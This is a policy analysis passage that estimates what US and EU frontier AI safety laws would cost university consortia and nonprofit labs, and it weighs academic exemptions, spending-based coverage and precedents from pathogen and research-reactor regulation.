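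Nobody has measured what the full set of frontier duties would cost an academic developer, but adding up the cost of each duty gives a rough range. Suppose several universities form a consortium and train a model just above 10^26 FLOP on Blackwell chips at $2 an hour, which costs about $56 million in compute. The consortium spends the first 18 months of the three-year project on preparation, training and testing, then publishes the weights.

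### A budget for a university consortium

No law requires everything in this table. SB 1047 came closest, but it left out insurance and would have covered only training runs costing more than $100 million. "Sourced" means an outside body published the price, though always for a different kind of work.

| Cost over three years | Low | High | Basis of the low figure | Basis of the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
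| Security until release | $1.1 million | $7.2 million | Sourced: Pittsburgh's estimate for defence data | Partly assumed: RAND's 24-person SL3 team at $200,000 each |
| Idle time on machines that others may not share | $0 | $6.2 million | Assumed: none | Assumed: a tenth of the paid time |
| Written safety plan | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | Sourced: European estimate for makers of high-risk AI products, set-up only | Sourced: the same estimate, with two years of upkeep |
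| Safety tests | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | Assumed: one round of staff time, on the pattern of Apertus | Assumed: two rounds, one of them on altered versions |
| Three yearly audits | $0.3 million | $1.0 million | Sourced: Defense Department's price for a security certification | Sourced: Pittsburgh's price for the same |
| Reports to the state | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | Partly assumed: Commerce Department's hours at $100 each, 15 filers | Partly assumed: the same hours, five filers |
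| Insurance | $0 | $1.5 million | No current state law requires it | Assumed: $50 million of cover, 1% yearly chance of a full payout |
| Total | $2.0 million | $17.3 million | | |
| Share of the compute bill | 4% | 31% | | |

The table converts the European estimate from euros at an assumed rate of $1.15. The high total is more than eight times the low one, mostly because of security. The SL3 team and the idle machines make up $13.4 million of the $17.3 million. If the consortium could satisfy the law by describing the security it already had, as SB 53 seems to allow, the plan, tests and reports would cost $0.6 million to $1.4 million, or 1% to 3% of the compute bill. Yearly audits like those in Illinois would raise that share to 2% to 4%.

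On older H100s at $2 per GPU-hour, compute would cost $139 million, enough for SB 1047 to have applied. The low total for compliance would then be 1.5% of the compute cost, and the high total 19%.

The budget omits some costs, such as fees regulators may charge, because nobody has published a price for them. Under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, a new state division would have charged enough in fees, including one for filing each certification, to cover its own costs, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York and Illinois also make large developers share the cost of running their laws. The budget covers only three years, although some duties would continue for as long as the weights stayed online.

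If the consortium paid even the low total out of a fixed $56 million budget, it would have enough left for only about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the threshold, so it would do better to plan the smaller run from the start.

### The same duties at a hundredth of the size

Suppose a nonprofit lab trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, at a compute cost of $560,000. No US state law comes close to covering it, so its budget is useful mainly for estimating the costs that small developers avoid because of the compute thresholds.

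If the lab had to buy the same security, tests, audits and insurance as the consortium, only the cost of idle machines would fall with the size of the run. The total would be between $2.0 million and $11.2 million, or 3.6 to 20 times the compute bill. That estimate is too high, because a small lab would find cheaper ways to meet most of these requirements. The best available evidence on how much it would save comes from a different set of rules.

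The university association COGR surveyed 26 research institutions about federal rules that made researchers disclose their outside funding and appointments, including foreign ones. COGR's *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022) puts the average first-year cost at $444,008 for the 22 institutions with at least $100 million a year in federal research spending and $100,202 for the four smaller ones. The larger institutions paid 98 cents per $1,000 of federal research money, and the smaller ones paid $2.78.

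The larger group had about 12.6 times the research spending of the smaller one but only 4.4 times the compliance cost. If compliance cost rises as a fixed power of research spending, that power is ln 4.4 ÷ ln 12.6, or about 0.59. For a project with a hundredth of the spending, the compliance cost would then be roughly a fifteenth as large (100^−0.59).

| | Consortium, 10^26 FLOP | Lab, 10^24 FLOP, same prices | Lab, 10^24 FLOP, prices shrinking as in COGR's survey |
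|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | $56 million | $0.56 million | $0.56 million |
| Low total | $2.0 million (4%) | $2.0 million (360%) | $0.14 million (24%) |
| High total | $17.3 million (31%) | $11.2 million (2,000%) | $0.8 million (140%) |

Even with that shrinkage, the lab's low total as a share of its compute bill is more than six times the consortium's. The last column is only indicative because it extrapolates a pattern from four small institutions well beyond the survey's range and measures size by research spending instead of training compute.

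Costs also varied widely around the averages, from $4,687 to $1,469,303 among large institutions. Three institutions accounted for about three-quarters of the large group's spending on information technology. The median large institution spent about $269,000, and using medians for both groups would put the lab's low total at more than half of its compute bill. The figures could be too high, because COGR lobbies for universities on this issue, the institutions volunteered, and some of the reported costs were projections. They could also be too low, because COGR left out faculty time and the recurring part of the technology and training costs.

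### Why a grant rarely covers it

A research grant has a fixed budget. If a legislature adds a duty after the award, or an auditor charges more than expected, the university has to pay the extra cost. A three-year grant awarded in early 2026 would probably have no budget line for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

American universities recover part of what they spend on buildings, utilities and administration through indirect costs, a percentage added to each federal grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026) describes how each university negotiates a rate with the government, generally between 30% and 70%, which applies to a base that includes salaries, supplies and travel. At a rate of 50%, a grant with $10 million in base costs brings in another $5 million.

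Compliance staff would normally count as administration, so a university would recover almost none of the added cost. In 1991, after investigations led to allegations that universities had overcharged, the White House budget office capped the administrative part of the indirect cost rate at 26% of the base. COGR reports that nearly all universities already spend more than that. If an AI law raised a university's administrative costs from 30 to 31 cents per dollar of the base, the university would still recover only 26 cents.

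Small institutions are least able to absorb the difference. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) said that the actual indirect cost at institutions with under $50 million in federal grants is 76%. The cap applies only to colleges and universities, so an independent nonprofit lab with federal grants could include the cost in its own indirect cost rate. A lab funded by donations would have to ask its donors to cover it.

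The formula also fits large training runs badly. The base excludes equipment and capital spending, so a consortium that bought $56 million of chips would receive no indirect money on the purchase. It also excludes rental costs, so whether rented chips count may depend on how the university classifies the contract. When a university passes money on to partners, only the first $50,000 of each partner's share counts in its base. The lead university in a consortium could therefore run the compliance office for everyone while recovering indirect costs mostly on its own part of the work.

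A locked machine room might count as a facility, and facilities costs have no cap, but including it would raise the university's overall rate. The consortium could also write its security team into the grant as a direct cost. COGR objects that this doesn't help unless the funder makes the grant bigger. Otherwise the professor has to make do with fewer students or a smaller model. If the grant can't cover the cost, the university has to use its own funds, and the administration has to choose this project over something else.

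### The dispute over the rate

The rate has been in dispute since February 2025, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would pay every institution 15%. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department followed. In the example above, a 15% rate would cut the $5 million to $1.5 million. The $3.5 million loss exceeds the consortium's low estimate for AI compliance.

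Courts blocked all four policies. In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH, finding that the cap violated a spending law and the health department's own regulations, according to APLU's *First Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Block on NIH Cuts F&A* (2026). APLU, an association of public universities, was one of the groups that sued. The administration did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the deadline and dropped its other three appeals, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). Congress also wrote the existing rates into several laws for 2026. The President's budget request for 2027 nevertheless includes the 15% cap again.

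The administration has also proposed a rule on federal grants that would leave negotiated indirect cost rates alone but tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal" (Zhang 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*). A university that raised its rate to pay for a secure machine room could then lose grants because of it.

A stopgap spending law blocks the rule until 11 December 2026, according to the law firm Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. What happens after that depends on the 2027 spending bills. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* noted on 19 November, while negotiations were still open, that the Senate's versions would keep the rates universities had negotiated in fiscal 2024 but would not block the rule.

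University and research associations have proposed a replacement, the Fiscal Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, which would account for overhead more precisely and phase in over two years. It might let a university charge for AI compliance more openly. The budget office worries that it could raise payments to large organisations without making the system simpler. COGR's older, narrower suggestion to exempt certain compliance costs from the 26% cap would help more directly.

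### Researchers' own time

The consortium's budget leaves out most of the hours that professors and students would spend on forms, training and security checks. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a joint body of federal agencies and research institutions, has run several surveys on this kind of work. For an early one, it invited 23,325 faculty members who led federally funded projects (Rockwell, 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). In 2018 it invited 56,869, and 11,167 of them (about 20%) took part, according to a meeting summary from the University of Miami (2018).

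In the two earlier rounds, respondents said that administrative requirements took 42.3% of their research time, according to slides published by the National Academies. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities* gives a figure of 44% for 2018.

These numbers are a poor measure of the cost of regulation. They are researchers' own estimates, and people annoyed by paperwork may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The estimates also cover every requirement at once, probably including work that a careful lab would do anyway. The average changed by less than two points over more than a decade, so the survey is probably not sensitive enough to detect the effect of any single rule.

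If 100 people on the consortium's project each lost one hour a week for 50 weeks a year, they would lose 15,000 hours over three years. At $100 an hour, that is $1.5 million, about three-quarters of the low total in the budget, though no office would be billed for it.

### What pathogen rules did to research

In biology, security rules may have seriously damaged research. In 2001 and 2002 Congress restricted who could work with dangerous pathogens and added many procedures for that work. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) analysed the published research on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, with the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a control.

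The number of papers rose, but funding rose much faster. Before the laws, researchers published 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of funding, and afterwards three. For Ebola the figure fell from 14 to six, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of the research. They also found that author turnover was higher than in the *Klebsiella* literature and that some foreign institutions had dropped out of collaborations. Contrary to expectations, the work had not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions.

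It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused. Funding for these pathogens had "shot through the roof", according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. A sudden increase in funding tends to go to buildings, equipment and researchers new to the field before it produces papers, so output per dollar might have fallen without any new rules. The *Klebsiella* control can't separate the two effects, because that research presumably missed most of the new money as well as the new restrictions.

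Even so, a doubling of costs is far more than the 31% at the top of the consortium's budget. The budget may be missing losses that only show up later in the publication record, such as people leaving the field. The cases also differ in that an anthrax laboratory must guard its samples for as long as it has them, whereas an open-weight developer can stop guarding a model on the day it publishes. The comparison probably fits best where a university keeps its weights secret and many researchers must work on them under SL3 limits.

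### Sharing the cost

Because much of the cost is fixed, sharing it among more projects would reduce the cost of each. If one central office and one secure environment served five training projects, the low estimate for security, $1.1 million, would fall to about $0.2 million per project. But no academic project has reached 10^26 FLOP, so for some years a dedicated office would have at most one covered project.

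A more realistic plan would add AI duties to the office that already handles defence or genomic data. Universities have handled other rules this way. In COGR's survey, 22 of the 26 institutions gave the disclosure work to existing staff, and most of those that added staff hired only one or two people. Northeastern University has one and a half full-time staff for research security compliance, according to the National Academies workshop. That might be enough to file reports and keep records, but an SL3 team needs at least 24 people.

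A public computing cluster could take on more of the security because it controls the machines. California's planned cluster, CalCompute, is the natural candidate. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), under SB 53 a 14-member consortium would design CalCompute once the legislature appropriated money. Four of the members would come from universities and national laboratories, and the plan is due by 1 January 2027. CalCompute would be a fully owned cloud platform with its own staff to run it and support users. It would sit inside the University of California if possible, and the university could accept private donations for it.

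The bill doesn't list a compliance service among CalCompute's functions, though a host could offer one. The consortium's run would need about 3,800 Blackwell chips for ten months. Under SL3, the cluster would have to keep those chips separate from other users' chips, so the idle time would remain, but the state or its donors would pay for it. The host could reuse the guards, access controls and on-call incident team for the next project. In the high estimate, the host might cover most of the $13.4 million for security and idle machines. The researchers would still be responsible for the safety plan and the tests, since both depend on the model.

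The universities would also keep the legal duties. SB 53 places its obligations on the person who trains the model, and nothing in it lets a developer transfer them to a host. If CalCompute's staff left a door unlocked that a university's published framework described as locked, the university could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A contract could require the host to repay the penalty, but the universities would have to negotiate it before training began.

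## Exemptions and lighter duties for universities and nonprofits

Legislators can exempt universities from safety duties instead of helping them pay to comply. New York bases its exemption on the type of institution, while the European Union exempts research use and some open-source publishing. Several federal proposals have no academic exemption, but reserve their heavier duties for organisations that spend a lot on AI, which few if any universities do.

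### New York's exemption

The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster points out that California's SB 53 has no such clause.

New York's exemption removes every duty where it applies. A university that trained a frontier model for research would not have to produce a transparency report or report incidents, and even the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not apply to it. Rich universities such as Columbia and Cornell gain the most, because their revenue would otherwise put them in the large tier, while a small college would have had only the lower tier's duties.

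Universities outside New York lost their exemption in 2026. The version the legislature passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), exempted accredited colleges and universities without specifying a location. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) added the words "in New York state". The law applies to any frontier model deployed even partly in New York, which seems to include weights that New Yorkers can download. If Stanford and Columbia published identical research models, Stanford would need a safety framework and a disclosure statement and would have to pay a share of the new office's costs, while Columbia would be exempt.

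This difference could cause legal trouble. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that limiting the law to models with a link to New York could help it survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce. An exemption for in-state universities would weaken that defence. Nonprofit status would not remove the problem, since in 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly Maine residents.

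The RAISE Act also does not define "academic research." A professor's experiment surely qualifies, but a company-funded project or a model that a university hospital uses to schedule patients is less clear. The words "to the extent" suggest that a university keeps the exemption for its research and owes duties for everything else, which is hard to apply when one training run serves both research and other purposes.

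The exemption for accredited colleges does not cover independent nonprofit labs such as the Allen Institute for AI and the Arc Institute. Empire AI (2025) lists the Flatiron Institute, a Manhattan research centre funded by the Simons Foundation, as a member alongside six universities. The law exempts the consortium and its computing institute at Buffalo but does not mention the members. Flatiron would therefore owe duties for a model it trained in its own name on the consortium's machines, while nobody would owe any if the consortium trained the same model. The consortium's exemption is also not limited to research, so as worded it would cover training a commercial product.

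Most independent labs lose little by being left out of the exemption, because they would be in the lower tier anyway. The exemption mainly makes up for the way the revenue test treats universities.

### When a company buys a university's model

An exemption for universities could let a company avoid the law by having a university train a model and then buying it. To prevent this, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act made the buyer the large developer, with all of its duties, if the original developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights.

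The rule would have been easy to avoid because it covered only transfers of all rights. A university could have kept a single right, such as permission to go on using the model in teaching. Universities also tend to license their inventions to companies and keep ownership, so the rule might have applied to few deals.

The 2026 amendment dropped the transfer rule when it repealed and replaced the whole article. In December 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the governor's replacement text resembled California's SB 53 almost word for word. SB 53 has no academic exemption, so it did not need a transfer rule to protect one. The final New York law has the exemption without the rule, probably because the drafters started from SB 53.

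The new article's only mention of transfers is a requirement that a large frontier developer renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the model changes. Buying a model does not make the buyer a frontier developer, because a frontier developer is now defined as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.

Suppose Columbia trains a model for research and sells it to a software company that has $2 billion in revenue but has never trained a frontier model. Columbia was exempt when it trained the model, and the company is not a frontier developer, so possibly neither has to publish a framework or report an incident. The state could argue that Columbia owes these duties because selling a model is not academic research, although Columbia would no longer control the model. If OpenAI bought the model instead, the duties would probably apply, because OpenAI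 is already a large frontier developer and its framework has to cover its frontier models, presumably including one it bought.

New York's new office probably could not use its rule-making power to make buyers responsible, because the statute itself defines a frontier developer.

### The AI Alliance's campaign

Some universities belong to the AI Alliance, which campaigned against the RAISE Act even though the act exempted universities. The group spent between about $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people, according to figures from Meta's public ad library reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, The Verge, 2025). The campaign began on 23 November 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill, and warned that the bill would "stifle job growth".

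The Alliance's members included New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Notre Dame and Louisiana State, as well as the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. When Field asked the universities whether they knew about the advertisements, only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by publication. Their membership is therefore poor evidence that they opposed the bill. AI Alliance (2025) had nonetheless written to New York's legislative leaders in June on behalf of "academic experts" and nonprofits as well as companies, predicting that the bill would act as a de facto ban on releasing large open-source models in the state.

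On its campaign page, the AI Alliance criticised the academic exemption because it "does not address safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose". It also complained that company laboratories had no research exemption, and warned that these laboratories might leave New York or stop working with academics there. The Alliance wanted the governor to reject the bill, and cited the academic exemption as evidence that the bill was inconsistent. It did not ask for duties on universities.

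The objection is still sound, whoever makes it. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can do so whether a company or a professor trained it. An academic model could even be easier to steal or misuse than a company's, because universities share their clusters among many projects, have high staff turnover and usually publish their models' weights.

Supporters of an exemption can answer that universities produce knowledge other people use for free and have little revenue to pay for compliance. Academic models have also been well behind the frontier, so exempting them has reduced public safety little so far. These points justify relief from the expensive duties much better than relief from all of them. In the consortium's budget, reporting to the state costs $0.1 million to $0.3 million out of a total of up to $17.3 million. Under New York's exemption, the state gives up universities'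 incident reports, which are cheap to write and would be among the most useful to the state.

Exemptions could also draw companies closer to universities, the opposite of what the Alliance predicted. An exemption would give a company in a joint project a reason to let the university do the training in the university's name. A company and a research institution can work closely on one model, as NVIDIA and the Arc Institute did on Evo 2.

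### Why "nonprofit" is a poor test

New York could have helped independent labs by exempting all nonprofits, but a nonprofit can later create a commercial subsidiary, as OpenAI did. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners and a promise to share its research, and it raised about $130 million in donations over the following years. In 2019 its leaders concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they wanted, so they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

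A nonprofit exemption written in 2018 would have covered OpenAI. By 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, its eligibility would have depended on whether the exemption was based on the status of the nonprofit parent or of the company it controlled. The state laws' revenue test avoids this problem by combining the revenue of all affiliates.

Nonprofit status restricts who may receive an organisation's profits, but it doesn't limit the organisation's income, the size of its models or the influence of its donors. The AI Alliance is a nonprofit, according to Field, although many of its members are large companies. If an association like this trained a model on its members' chips, a nonprofit exemption would cover the model even though companies had paid for it. The affiliate rule might not prevent this, because a company that gives money or chips does not necessarily control the recipient.

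A narrower exemption could require that a lab have no commercial affiliate, sell nothing based on the model and receive no more than a fixed share of its support from any one company. Arc might fail the last condition because of NVIDIA's contribution. These conditions would at least make officials ask who was paying for the training run, which a lab's nonprofit status does not show.

### The EU's exemptions for research and open source

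The EU's AI Act applies to developers regardless of what kind of institution they are. It exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development work before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

Publication usually ends that protection. The Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and the Act covers free supply. A university might still argue that giving weights away is not supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Act's definition requires. One of the recitals, the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, supports the university. Under it, people who develop models for scientific research do not need to comply, although legislators wanted to encourage them to do so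 voluntarily.

The Swiss developers of Apertus did not rely on this argument. They filled in the Commission's template for training data and published their models under a licence that allows commercial use, which would make a claim of "sole purpose" hard to defend. A university that wanted the research exemption would be safer keeping the weights in its own laboratory.

The research exemption also has no compute limit. A university could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's systemic-risk threshold, and use it only for its own experiments without having to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A thief who stole the weights could do as much damage with them as if a company had trained the model.

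Open-source developers receive a different and smaller exemption. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information package for companies that build on the model. It must still produce a copyright policy and a training-data summary, as the Apertus team did.

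A developer loses this relief if the model has systemic risk, and can lose it by charging for the model or using too restrictive a licence. The Commission's guidelines do not accept a licence limited to research or non-commercial use as open source. Academics often choose such licences to keep companies from profiting from their work. A university that did so would strengthen its claim to a research purpose but lose the open-source exemption.

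### Basing duties on AI spending

Members of Congress and some companies have proposed rules that depend on the size of a developer's AI business. Lawyers call this entity-based regulation because the duties depend mainly on the organisation and only partly on the model.

The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no academic exemption in its definitions. A frontier developer is any "entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a model above the compute threshold. Because the definition does not limit "entity" to nongovernmental ones, a state university would find it harder to argue that it was not covered. Only large frontier developers must undergo audits and publish frameworks. These are developers that had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.

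That spending test solves most of the problem that SB 53's revenue test creates for universities. The consortium's $56 million of compute and its highest compliance estimate of $17.3 million total $73.3 million, about 7% of the $1 billion threshold. At the same price, a university would have to buy about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP within three years to reach the threshold through compute alone. Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill tied coverage to research investment so that smaller innovators would avoid one-size-fits-all rules.

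The bill's lower tier would burden a university more than the state laws' lower tier does. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and a transparency report that includes risk assessments. Unauthorised access to model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend any frontier developer's model, including a professor's, if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

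In two other drafts, whether a university is covered depends largely on which money the law counts. Anthropic's proposal, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly income from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Tuition and patient fees would not count, so a university would have no duties under it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft Great American AI Act, which would cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. That would exempt very small charities but hardly any research universities.

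The table shows how the rules apply to two hypothetical developers, a private university with revenue above $500 million and a nonprofit lab with an income of $100 million. Each trains a model with 10^26 FLOP for $56 million and publishes it.

| Rule | Private university | Independent nonprofit lab |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | No duties if in New York and doing research, otherwise the large tier | Lower tier |
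| SB 53 | Large tier | Lower tier |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| Anthropic's proposal | No duties | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties, unless it can still claim the research exemption | The same |

Spending is also an imperfect sign of danger. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so a lab that trained on donated chips or a national supercomputer might record almost no spending. The AI Alliance made a related complaint about the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, saying it would exclude smaller foreign developers because of their compute spending, regardless of how well their models performed.

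### Academics in licensing proposals

Proposals to license frontier models contain little about academics as developers. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that would require companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. The framework treats researchers as outsiders who should receive data from companies to evaluate their models.

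CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI also favoured licensing that year. Its leaders wanted to leave companies and open-source projects alone if their models stayed below a high level of capability. Similarly, the April 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern and required federal permits for the more dangerous ones. It offered a fast-track exemption for plainly narrow tools such as fraud detectors. A university would have avoided the permit requirement by building a less dangerous model. Early drafts of SB 1047 applied the same principle by exempting safe models.

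This approach addresses the complaint that danger depends on the model, but it does not help a developer with little money whose model is dangerous. It also requires someone to measure capability reliably, and critics of SB 1047 doubted that anyone could.

Licensing is again under discussion in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system that would require approval before an advanced model's release. An open-weight developer would have more at stake in that decision than a company selling online access. A regulator could later withdraw approval for the company's model, but nobody can recall published weights, so a careful regulator would have reason to take longer over a university's application to publish them.

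### The precedent of university research reactors

Nuclear law is a long-running example of lighter licensing for universities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses about thirty research and test reactors in the United States, most of which belong to universities. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" on research reactors as safety and security allow, so that widespread and diverse research can continue.

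Under minimum regulation, a university still needs a licence for its reactor and licences for the people who operate it. It must also have emergency and security plans, and NRC inspectors visit. The relief is mainly financial. The NRC charges more than $5 million a year for a commercial power reactor, but nonprofit educational institutions pay no annual fee for their research reactors. The NRC's definition of such an institution covers only accredited institutions that award degrees, so an independent nonprofit laboratory would not qualify, just as it does not under New York's definition.

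The Price-Anderson Act also exempts universities from buying the nuclear insurance that other operators must carry. If a university's reactor has an accident, the federal government covers public claims above $250,000, up to $500 million.

One of the security duties also depends on federal money. Since 1986 the NRC has required research reactors to replace highly enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker could use, with a safer fuel, but only when federal funding for the change is available and a suitable fuel exists. Many universities have converted. MIT and the University of Missouri were still using highly enriched fuel in the mid-2020s because no one had yet qualified a replacement for their reactors. A duty with conditions can therefore leave a known danger in place for decades.

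Since 2019, Congress has also let a reactor keep a research licence as long as no more than 75% of its yearly costs go towards commercial sales and no more than half go towards selling energy. A similar limit would help New York decide when a university's model stops being academic research, because an accountant could check whether the university meets it. The limit would not address model weights that a university gives away.

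The comparison with reactors fails on size. The NRC can regulate universities more lightly partly because their reactors are small. MIT's reactor has a thermal power of 6 megawatts, about a five-hundredth of a large power station's, so an accident there could release far less radioactive material. A university that trained a 10^26 FLOP model would have one as large as the company models the state laws were written to cover. The nearest equivalent of a small reactor is a model below the compute threshold, which already carries no duties.

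Public indemnity would also cost the government more than it would save the university. At the illustrative 1% yearly chance of a full payout used earlier, promising to cover $500 million would cost the government an expected $5 million a year, or $15 million over the consortium's three-year project. The consortium would save only the $1.5 million it might have spent on a $50 million policy. However, victims could collect up to ten times as much as they could under that policy.

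But an indemnified university would have little of its own money at risk. Nuclear law makes up for that weaker financial incentive to be careful with licences and inspections. New York's RAISE Act provides for neither licences nor inspectors. The state's new office will review documents and collect incident reports, but the Act exempts the state's research universities from sending the office anything.
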